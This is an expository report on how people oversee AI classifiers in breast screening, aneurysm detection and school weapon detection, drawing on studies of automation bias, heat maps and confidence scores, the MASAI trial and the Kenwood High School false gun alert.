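Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

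| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean needless tests.

The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to hospitals. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that the researchers made up the suggestions, that real products make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers. The table also compares results under wrong suggestions with results under correct ones rather than with unaided reading, so part of the gap is probably help from the correct suggestions. But people have less reason to become suspicious of a product that is nearly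 always right than of one that often makes mistakes. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a real software product that marks possible aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) on brain scans. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The software had placed at least one false mark on ten of the scans. Without it, the three inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked places as certainly normal in 19 of 30 ratings. With it, that fell to 7 of 30, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended for these places rose from 9 to 21. The number of "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14 for the three moderately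 experienced readers, which could be chance, and stayed at 19 for the three very experienced readers.

The software also raised inexperienced readers' sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers chose the scans based on the software's correct and false marks, so the study provides little evidence about aneurysms that the software misses.

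Three readers per group are too few to show that experience protects people, especially since Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The results may differ partly because the tasks do. A specialist can look closely at a marked artery and see that it is a harmless loop, whereas the boundary between two BI-RADS categories is a matter of judgement. Sánchez similarly hypothesises that AI helps more when a clinician can easily check its output.

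Two of the readers in the aneurysm study said that possible legal consequences would make them follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it. This concern gives a miss more weight in the formula for β, and a better explanation of the software's output would not change that weight.

People don't always accept what software suggests. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied screening in which a second reader sees the first reader's opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with an AI first reader as with a human one. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

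### Missed cancers and misplaced marks

Software can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammography cases and then read them again six weeks later with a commercial product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software missed the cancer in 14 cases, and the readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. An eye tracker recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases when the readers used the software.

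On the 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they used the software. Deferring to the marks would have lowered it. Specificity probably rose because the product displays a suspicion score from 10 to 100 with each mark, and a low score can reassure a reader. One healthy mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it unaided, and two did so with the software. The readers also found fewer cancers with the software, which together with the drop in false alarms suggests that they needed stronger evidence before marking something. But the two results come from different cases, and the unaided reading always came first, so we can't tell from this study whether they did.

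A criterion shift doesn't explain all the effects of a suggested label. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people without medical training searched mammograms for masses. When the software put a red box in the wrong place, they missed more cancers than people who had no software. They also made more false alarms when a box appeared on an image with no mass. A lower criterion would have increased false alarms but reduced misses. The extra misses probably occurred because people looked at the box and then stopped searching.

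### Adding an explanation

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether heat maps help people catch wrong labels. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and six with it. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six and from a deliberately biased one for the rest. The biased model might, for example, rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

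| Change in accuracy from baseline | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but even a 7-point gain would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

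Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that the heat maps for the biased model highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have been an easy test for heat maps. Readers would seldom get such a clear hint in practice, since Chapagai and colleagues found that maps for wrong flags usually look about as sensible as maps for correct ones. Jabbour says that the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating. Here, clinicians had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realise that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, and then discount the prediction. These clinicians were not radiologists, who might have done better.

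Heat maps can also make people less accurate. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays), 54 of them students. Participants judged each image, then saw a heat map and judged it again. After viewing all of a patient's images, they saw the software's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. For patients with an abnormality, mean accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heat map and rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis.

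The fall in accuracy is a warning about heat maps from poor software, since this software diagnosed only 12 of 21 patients correctly. The recovery is weaker evidence for stating a diagnosis, because participants judged single images in the first two steps but all of the patient's images together in the last, and a fracture may be visible in only one view. Students' accuracy started at 63.3%, fell to 50.7% after the heat map and recovered only to 59.9% after the diagnosis. When the software was wrong, the whole group's mean accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heat map and to 57.5% after the diagnosis, so the diagnosis did not help people notice the software's errors.

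Better software doesn't necessarily make heat maps more useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

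### Why some studies find a benefit

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but the study included only cases in which the advice was correct. Someone who accepted all the advice in such a study would get every case right, so anything that makes people more willing to accept advice will raise their scores. The small gain from heat maps with Jabbour and colleagues' standard model could have the same cause.

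*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory to the advice itself. Discriminability is then a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and the criterion is how readily they accept it. A study with no incorrect advice can't measure this ability.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested four radiologists who had already classified the same 200 images without help, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The systematic review also describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than LIME maps. Counterfactual explanations alter an image to show what would have changed the label. Trust is a poor measure of success here because more trust in a wrong label makes the error harder to catch.

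Hypothesis-driven systems instead present evidence about the possible answers and let the person choose, without recommending a label. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that these systems keep people's decision criteria close to those they use without AI. This removes the influence of a suggested label, but people also need to become better at judging the evidence.

### Recording a judgement first

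The simplest remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the label. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 150 members of the public, who read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. For the last defendant, a fictitious AI system gave the opposite answer to the one the statements supported. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's answer, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards.

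But the first group then saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their own. Only 43.2% of them were right at this step, not clearly better than the 34.2% in the group that saw the AI's answer first. Few people (25 of the 150) adopted the AI's answer outright. Judging from the figures, 67 chose "medium", apparently splitting the difference between the AI and the witnesses. Writing down a judgement did not make people stand by it, but an auditor could use the written record to find correct judgements that people changed after seeing the AI's answer.

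Results from mammography look better. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten trainee radiologists assign each breast a category. Four weeks later, the trainees saw their own answers next to the software's output. They changed 9.7% of 2,230 readings, and their sensitivity to findings that experts considered suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3% with no clear loss of specificity. No group reread the images without the software, so some of the gain may have come from rereading the images.

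In the aneurysm study, the software cut the average time per scan by 30 to 64 seconds, depending on the readers' experience. A hospital that required a full unaided reading before showing the software's suggestion would lose that saving and spend extra time on cases where the reader and the software disagreed.

A milder version hides the marks until the reader has searched the image. Kunar and Watson cite an experiment in which readers missed fewer targets this way than when they saw the marks from the start. However, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found little overall difference in d′ between showing the marks automatically and showing them only when readers asked for them.

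### Showing the software's confidence

Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a reviewer can rely more on strong suggestions than on weak ones, in line with the formula for β. The three-zone framework for mammograms works on the same principle, and its early results were promising.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of confidence scores, and of training overseers, as inconsistent across studies. In a study reported in RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammography exams with and without software that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. They separated cancers from healthy cases better with the software, and their average reading time did not clearly change. But the study did not compare scored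 marks with unscored ones, so the improvement may not be due to the scores.

Confidence scores help little with the errors that matter most. The radiography software gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence, and a reviewer who trusted that number would have had less reason to look again. When software misses a cancer, there may be no mark to score. Lowering the display threshold would reveal more of these cancers but take up readers' time. In the eye-tracking study, cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

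### Warnings and training

Kunar and Watson tested whether warning people about the software's errors makes them rely on it less. In their first experiment, 40 people with no medical training searched 400 mammograms, half of which contained a mass. Some had read that the software's red boxes greatly help people find cancers. Others had read that a wrong box was likely to make them miss one. This mild warning had no effect. A second experiment used a stronger warning and told people to ignore the boxes. People given this warning made fewer false alarms and missed fewer masses when the box was wrong, and they still benefited when it was right.

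The third experiment used the strong warning but put a mass in only 10% of the images. The warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. This is discouraging for screening, where cancer is much rarer and a miss is usually the worse error. The method does take almost no time, since people only have to read a page of instructions.

Longer courses have not been shown to work better. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm from wrong suggestions.

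Both studies dealt with AI mistakes in general, rather than the particular mistakes of one product. A radiologist who knows that a product confuses chest drains with pneumothorax can look for a drain whenever it flags one. That ought to improve discriminability, whereas a general warning mostly tells people to be more suspicious. This benefit still needs testing, and an auditor would have to identify the product's typical errors first and update the list when the software changes.

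Dratsch also recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions. The closest evidence comes from *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*. Filming people as they searched images shifted their criterion but did not significantly change their d′.

### Planting known errors

A person checking an accurate classifier rarely sees a wrong label, and people are bad at finding rare things. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets make up well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because of a change in their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report one. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, changing how often the photo and the face failed to match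 changed people's criterion but not their d′, which measures how well they can tell a mismatch from a match.

One possible remedy is to mix in cases with known answers and tell reviewers afterwards how they did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most laboratory attempts to fix the rare-target problem failed. However, a short period of practice with frequent targets and full feedback seemed to help people in a later session with rare targets and no feedback. There is some evidence that this practice also helps airport screeners, but the researchers had not been able to try it in radiology.

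For oversight of a classifier, the planted cases would be images with wrong labels, both false flags and missed findings. The Singapore radiologists took 32 seconds per X-ray. At that rate, adding five planted cases to every hundred real ones would add less than three minutes of reading time. Somebody also has to prepare the cases, and the hospital must keep them out of real patients' records.

Planted errors also let an auditor measure how often a reviewer catches wrong labels, which ordinary work seldom reveals. The auditor needs a fair number of them for a useful estimate. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The auditor must also count the correct labels the reviewer overturns, because a reviewer who expects planted errors may reject more labels, correct or not.

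## Dividing the work between classifier and people

In most experiments on suggested labels, one person sees one suggestion and gives one answer. An organisation that deploys a classifier also has to decide which cases a person sees, what that person may do about a wrong label, and who else needs to know about it. In breast screening, a large trial found that software can take over part of the image reading without obvious harm to patients. At a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, armed police came in response to a classifier's mistake even though three officials had caught it within two minutes.

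### The MASAI trial

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all are normal. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 105,900 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

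The trial randomly split the women into two equal groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Most then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some are visible on the mammogram but the readers miss them, while others grow quickly afterwards. The rate is a good way to judge a division of work because it measures what happened to patients rather than how the radiologists and the software classified the images.

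| | One or two radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arrangement also cut the reading workload by 44%, as the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). If 100 women normally need 200 readings, a 44% cut leaves 112, so roughly one woman in eight still had a second reader.

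The researchers had decided in advance that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. It passed narrowly, with a rate 0.88 times the rate without AI and a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Science Media Centre Spain describes this as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with no change or an 18% increase. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but this difference could easily be chance.

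The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it's easy to misread. Screening researchers usually calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. On that definition, the published rates imply these approximate counts:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

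Radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer turned up between screenings. If the extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, the number found between screenings would have fallen much further. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, and finding those sooner is the purpose of screening. But some might never have caused any harm, and treating them does the patient no good. Two years of follow-up can't show how many there were of each kind.

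### What MASAI does not separate

MASAI used the score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram, and it also changed what they saw by adding detection support. Moving to a single reader may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the detection support more than made up for them. In that case, two radiologists with the support would have found even more. Separating the two effects would take two further groups, one where the score decided the number of readers but they had no detection support, and one where two readers always had the support.

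The trial also didn't measure how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. A radiologist reading alone has a reason to be less suspicious of a mammogram that the software rates as low risk. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some readers would then miss a cancer they would have found unaided. In Sweden too, readers may have missed some cancers this way while the software pointed out enough others to make up for them. A health service can reasonably care only about the total number of cancers found, but MASAI's results don't prove that radiologists oversee the software well.

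Miranda Gómez notes as further limits that the MASAI trial took place in one country and used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and readers with moderate to high experience. The trial is still much better evidence about screening than an experiment with 50 selected mammograms, because it followed real patients, among whom cancer occurred at its normal rate.

A larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and has a budget of £10 million. The trial is testing whether AI can replace one of the two people who now read each mammogram, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026).

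MASAI recorded only about 175 interval cancers across both groups, so EDITH has a much better chance of showing whether AI changes their number. Britain also invites women every three years, less often than Sweden, so a missed cancer has more time to grow. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

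The order in which people and software read also matters. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which researchers ran software on 30,724 past examinations. They estimated that sending only the higher-risk ones to radiologists could cut human reading by about 70%, but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If screening finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about one additional miss for every 7,400 women. The software might offset some of these misses by flagging cancers that radiologists had overlooked, but a study of old examinations can't show how radiologists would respond to those flags.

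The French study used software as a second check on mammograms that a radiologist had already read as "normal" or "benign". Because the radiologist decides first, the software can raise a suspicion but can't lead the radiologist to dismiss one. However, radiologists still have to do all the first readings, which is the work that programmes short of radiologists most want to reduce.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

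In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it, which goes a step further than MASAI. Vara describes it as the first product certified to do this. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the software may close only cases it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads every other examination. The certificate covers organised screening programmes and excludes women who come to a doctor with symptoms. In 2018 the US regulator had already authorised a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease on its own.

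PRAIM, the largest published study behind the product, kept two radiologists on each case, which The Next Web points out is different from the arrangement the certificate now permits. In the study, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites screened 463,094 women. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways. According to Vara, an earlier certificate covered an arrangement between these two, in which the software acts as an independent second reader.

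MASAI can't fill the gap either, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial and so had a chance to see an obvious cancer even in one with a low score. Under Vara's new certificate, nobody has that chance with low-scoring mammograms. An auditor oversees the whole system instead, and much of the auditor's work is automatic.

The company's monitoring system, ATMON, tracks changes of mammography equipment at each site, the software's operating threshold, daily performance signals, and the rates at which the programme finds cancer and calls women back. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. This is a sensible design for a failure like the one Chapagai and colleagues found at Stanford, where a network flagged almost none of the patients with edema, because a change of that size should show up quickly in the daily figures.

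A smaller fault is much harder to detect. Suppose a site screens 10,000 women a year and finds 60 cancers. If the software starts clearing one in ten of these cancers as normal, the expected number falls from 60 to 54. Chance typically moves the yearly count by about 8 in either direction, so a count of 54 would not stand out. For a 10% fall to be twice as large as the usual random variation, the site would need about 400 expected cancers, which takes nearly seven years.

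Pooling data from many sites helps reveal a fault that they share. The Next Web found Vara's customer figures inconsistent, but even the lowest is over 150,000 screenings a month. At the same cancer rate, that would be about 900 cancers, and a 10% fall in detections across all sites would stand out within a month. A fault caused by one clinic's old machine would still be hidden in the average. Interval cancers would eventually reveal it, but they can take two years or more to appear. Radiologists could read a random sample of the cleared mammograms for an earlier warning, though the sample has to be large because few of those mammograms contain cancer.

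Returning a site to human reading also protects only future patients. A woman whose mammogram the software wrongly cleared the week before has already received a letter with a normal result. To help her, the programme would have to retrieve the stored images from the period in doubt and have radiologists read them.

Neither Vara nor The Next Web expects rapid change. National guidelines determine whether a programme may use the software this way, and no programme has to adopt it. The certificate makes it legal to sell the software for this use in Europe, but a randomised trial that counts interval cancers among women whose mammograms no person read would be much stronger evidence that this use is safe.

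### The alert at Kenwood High School

People have less time to review a report of a gun in a school than a mammogram. Baltimore County's public schools introduced Omnilert's gun-detection software in 2023 and connected it to more than 7,000 existing security cameras. When the software finds an object that looks like a gun and its score passes a threshold, Omnilert's staff look at the images first (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). If they pass the alert on, the school system's safety officials review it.

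Those officials can cancel the alert or validate it, in which case their department notifies the police. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. The school system gives this timeline:

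| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

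Officers drew their guns on Allen, who had only the crisps. Much of what is publicly known about the stop comes from a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed on 17 November 2026, and no court has ruled on its claims. The students allege that at least six police cars and eight officers arrived, and that officers ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Simpson (2026), in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, recounts their claim that one officer said after the search, "It's the Omnilert."

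The students are suing Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. They want damages and a court order barring the schools from using such software until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, since it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review.

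### What set off the alert

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the case and reported in November 2025. According to the Baltimore Banner, the inspector general attributed the alert to Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held an angled object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflective properties. A company spokesperson had given a different explanation, that the lighting on the bag made it look like a gun.

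These descriptions of the image are plausible, but they don't establish what caused the software's score. To find out, someone would have to edit the bag or the hand in the footage and run the software again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on X-rays. The officials who reviewed the alert didn't need to know the cause, because they looked at the picture and saw that it did not show a gun.

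The company's staff had also reviewed it and passed it on. The students allege that the software gave a 90% probability of a firearm and that these reviewers missed the error. The inspector general's figures suggest that the reviewers usually remove many false flags. They filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the schools over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than 4 would require a call to the police.

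Guns are rare among the objects that school cameras record, so low precision is expected. But these figures do not fully support the students' claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, because some of the alerts concerned replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look.

The inspector general also concluded that the software showed no racial bias, because it considers moving objects and not a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disputes this conclusion. The inspector general's reason doesn't rule out bias, because a classifier that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes on dark skin, for example if a dark hand and a dark object are harder to tell apart in poor light. Comparing the rates of false alarms for students with different skin tones would test for this. The grandfather also asks whether the principal would have reported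 the alert if the boys had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

At Kenwood, the people responsible for catching wrong labels caught the error, but the police still came because the cancelled alert remained on the phones of people who could call them. Fifteen people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

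One of the five was the principal, who opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on the hand on a phone could cause someone to miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators about noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and hearing from police that officers had cleared the school grounds. On its page *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, alleges that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that it was still active.

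The principal did not know that three officials had already looked at the image and dismissed it. Automation bias, or trusting the software too much, may also have contributed, but teaching principals to be more sceptical of the software would be risky. A principal who believes that an alert is still active has good reason to act on it even if fewer than one in a hundred such alerts is serious, because ignoring a real gun could lead to many deaths.

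Information was also lost at each step. The alert began as a score for an object in an image. By the time the first officer arrived, it was being described as "a suspicious person with a weapon", with no sign that a machine had made the identification or that anyone had doubted it. An officer who hears that description will reasonably expect an armed person, and would approach four teenagers at a picnic table very differently after hearing "a camera alert, cancelled by school safety at 7:06".

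The school system's response relied mainly on training. It retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025, and it told administrators to contact senior safety officials directly with concerns about an alert. Inadequate training may well have been part of the problem. Investigators were told that principals had received training in person before the system went live, but they couldn't confirm it because nobody produced attendance records. Yet the principal reported trying to contact safety staff that evening, and telling administrators to contact reviewers doesn't help when the reviewers don't answer.

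The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having everyone use the company's app instead of text messages so that they all see alerts in the same format. Switching to the app is more promising than another reminder if the app displays the cancellation over the image itself, where it stays visible when someone zooms in.

The Lawyers' Committee proposes changes that don't depend on the principal. Cancellations would go automatically into the dispatch system, dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers, and they would tell the officers when a call came from an AI alert. These proposals come from one side of a lawsuit, but they address the step that failed. At Kenwood, 11 minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's call, which is ample time for an automatic update to the dispatch record.

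The committee also wants the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This rule is harder to get right, because reviewers can wrongly dismiss a real gun, and a principal may know something they don't. Waiting for their agreement could then delay the police in an emergency. It might be safer for the dispatcher to send officers, tell them the alert is disputed, and contact the reviewers while the officers are on their way.

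None of these measures helps when the software raises no alert. Reviewers who see only alerts had nothing to review in January 2025, when a student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. An injured student is suing the company and alleges that the software failed to detect the gun.

### A signal that nobody can check by eye

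The reviewers at Kenwood could dismiss the alert quickly because it came with a picture. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a sensor that provides no picture to check. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes the product, Wi-AI, made by CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. Software looks for patterns that it associates with a concealed weapon and can alert staff by text message, email or dashboard.

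The Wi-Fi sensors can look for a gun inside a bag, where a camera can't see, and they don't film anyone. But the software had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, at which point the product might have become its main security system. Superintendent Mark Holtzman said it was "not near 95%."

Even 95% might not have been enough. If that figure meant the software correctly ignored 95% of students without weapons, a school with 1,000 such students would get about 50 false alarms every morning.

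A guard who receives one of these alarms can't judge it by examining the signal. The measurements are long lists of numbers describing how radio waves bounced around a doorway, and people have no experience recognizing a gun in them. A heat map could highlight the moments or frequencies that raised the score, but the guard still wouldn't know whether a gun or a water bottle disturbs those frequencies. A camera at the same door wouldn't help either, because the object is out of sight.

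Staff can check an alarm independently only by finding the student and searching the bag. That check is very reliable, but it means searching a student for every false alarm, whereas a reviewer with a picture can dismiss a false alarm without anyone at the school noticing. Staff also have to pick out the right student from a crowd walking through the entrance. If they get used to finding binders, they may start to let students pass without looking.

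The school switched the system off and for now relies on its OpenGate walk-through detectors. The district had used these in its secondary schools for two years and was extending them to all five elementary schools in September 2026, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026). A walk-through detector can also react to harmless objects, but the guard can check the student who set it off on the spot.

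CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said that Hempfield was a test site, not a full deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". That is a fair defence of the company, and it also makes the trial a good example of oversight. The district could tell from the false alarms that the network was inaccurate, without understanding how it worked, and another detector was still protecting the school in the meantime. The superintendent had the authority to end the trial, and the district will get its money back.

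### Seeing, time, authority and reach

Four conditions decide whether a person can prevent the harm from a wrong label. The person needs evidence that doesn't come from the classifier, enough time to examine it, and the authority to stop what happens next. The correction also has to reach whoever is about to act. The arrangements in screening and school security meet these conditions to very different degrees:

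| Arrangement | Independent evidence | Time to check | Authority to stop action | Does a correction reach those who act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | the mammogram | no emergency | radiologists decide whom to call back | yes, because their decision is the result |
| Vara, cleared mammograms | none for one patient, only figures for a site | weeks to years | monitoring returns the site to human reading | for later patients only |
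| Kenwood camera alert | images and video | about two minutes | three officials could cancel, but others could still call the police | not in this case |
| Wi-Fi sensor, if in regular use | none without a search | until the student walks on | staff decide whether to search | yes, if the person who searches also decides what to do |

Strength in three columns doesn't make up for weakness in the fourth. The safety driver in the Tempe crash had a view of the road, full control of the brakes and no need to inform anyone, but had only seconds to act and was looking down for nearly all of that time. The Kenwood reviewers had the picture, used their two minutes well and had formal authority to cancel, but this did not help the students.

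A simple calculation shows where effort would pay off. If a false alert stops only when a reviewer recognises it and the cancellation gets through, then

chance of stopping it = (chance that the reviewer recognises it) × (chance that the cancellation gets through).

Suppose the reviewer recognises 90% of false alerts and 80% of cancellations get through. The system then stops 72% of false alerts. Explanations that let the reviewer recognise every false alert would raise this to 80%, while a perfect link to the dispatcher would raise it to 90%. If the numbers were reversed, better explanations would help more. An organisation therefore has to measure both rates, but most of the research on explanation addresses only how well the reviewer recognises false alerts.

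The screening arrangements suggest that one way to avoid the second problem is to make the reviewer's decision a necessary step. In MASAI, a high score leads only to further reading, and no woman goes for further tests until a radiologist decides she should, so nobody has to pass on a cancellation. The procedure in Baltimore County was meant to work the same way, with police acting only on validated alerts. But the software sent copies of the unvalidated alert to people outside that procedure, and an ordinary phone call was enough to bypass it.

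Schools can run a drill to test whether cancellations get through, without waiting for another accident. They could issue a false alert, have the reviewers cancel it, and then ask a principal to report the original alert. They would warn the police and dispatchers beforehand so that nobody sends a car. If the dispatcher's screen still shows an active threat, the cancellation did not get through. The drill would take a few minutes and, unlike an attendance record for a training session, would show whether the next cancellation is likely to get through.

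## How repeated use changes human perception and skill

A reviewer who sees a classifier's label tends to shift their judgement of that case towards it. Someone who works with the same classifier for a long time may also start to judge differently before the label appears, or when the software is off. If so, their second look at the image is less independent of the classifier than it seems. Laboratory experiments show that people can pick up a system's consistent errors within a single session, and that an accurate system can improve their judgement. The evidence that months of use erode a doctor's skill is much less certain.

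### Learning a network's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. This bias was strongest at the start and then shrank.

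The researchers trained a network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups, half of which were sadder. The network answered "more sad" for 65%.

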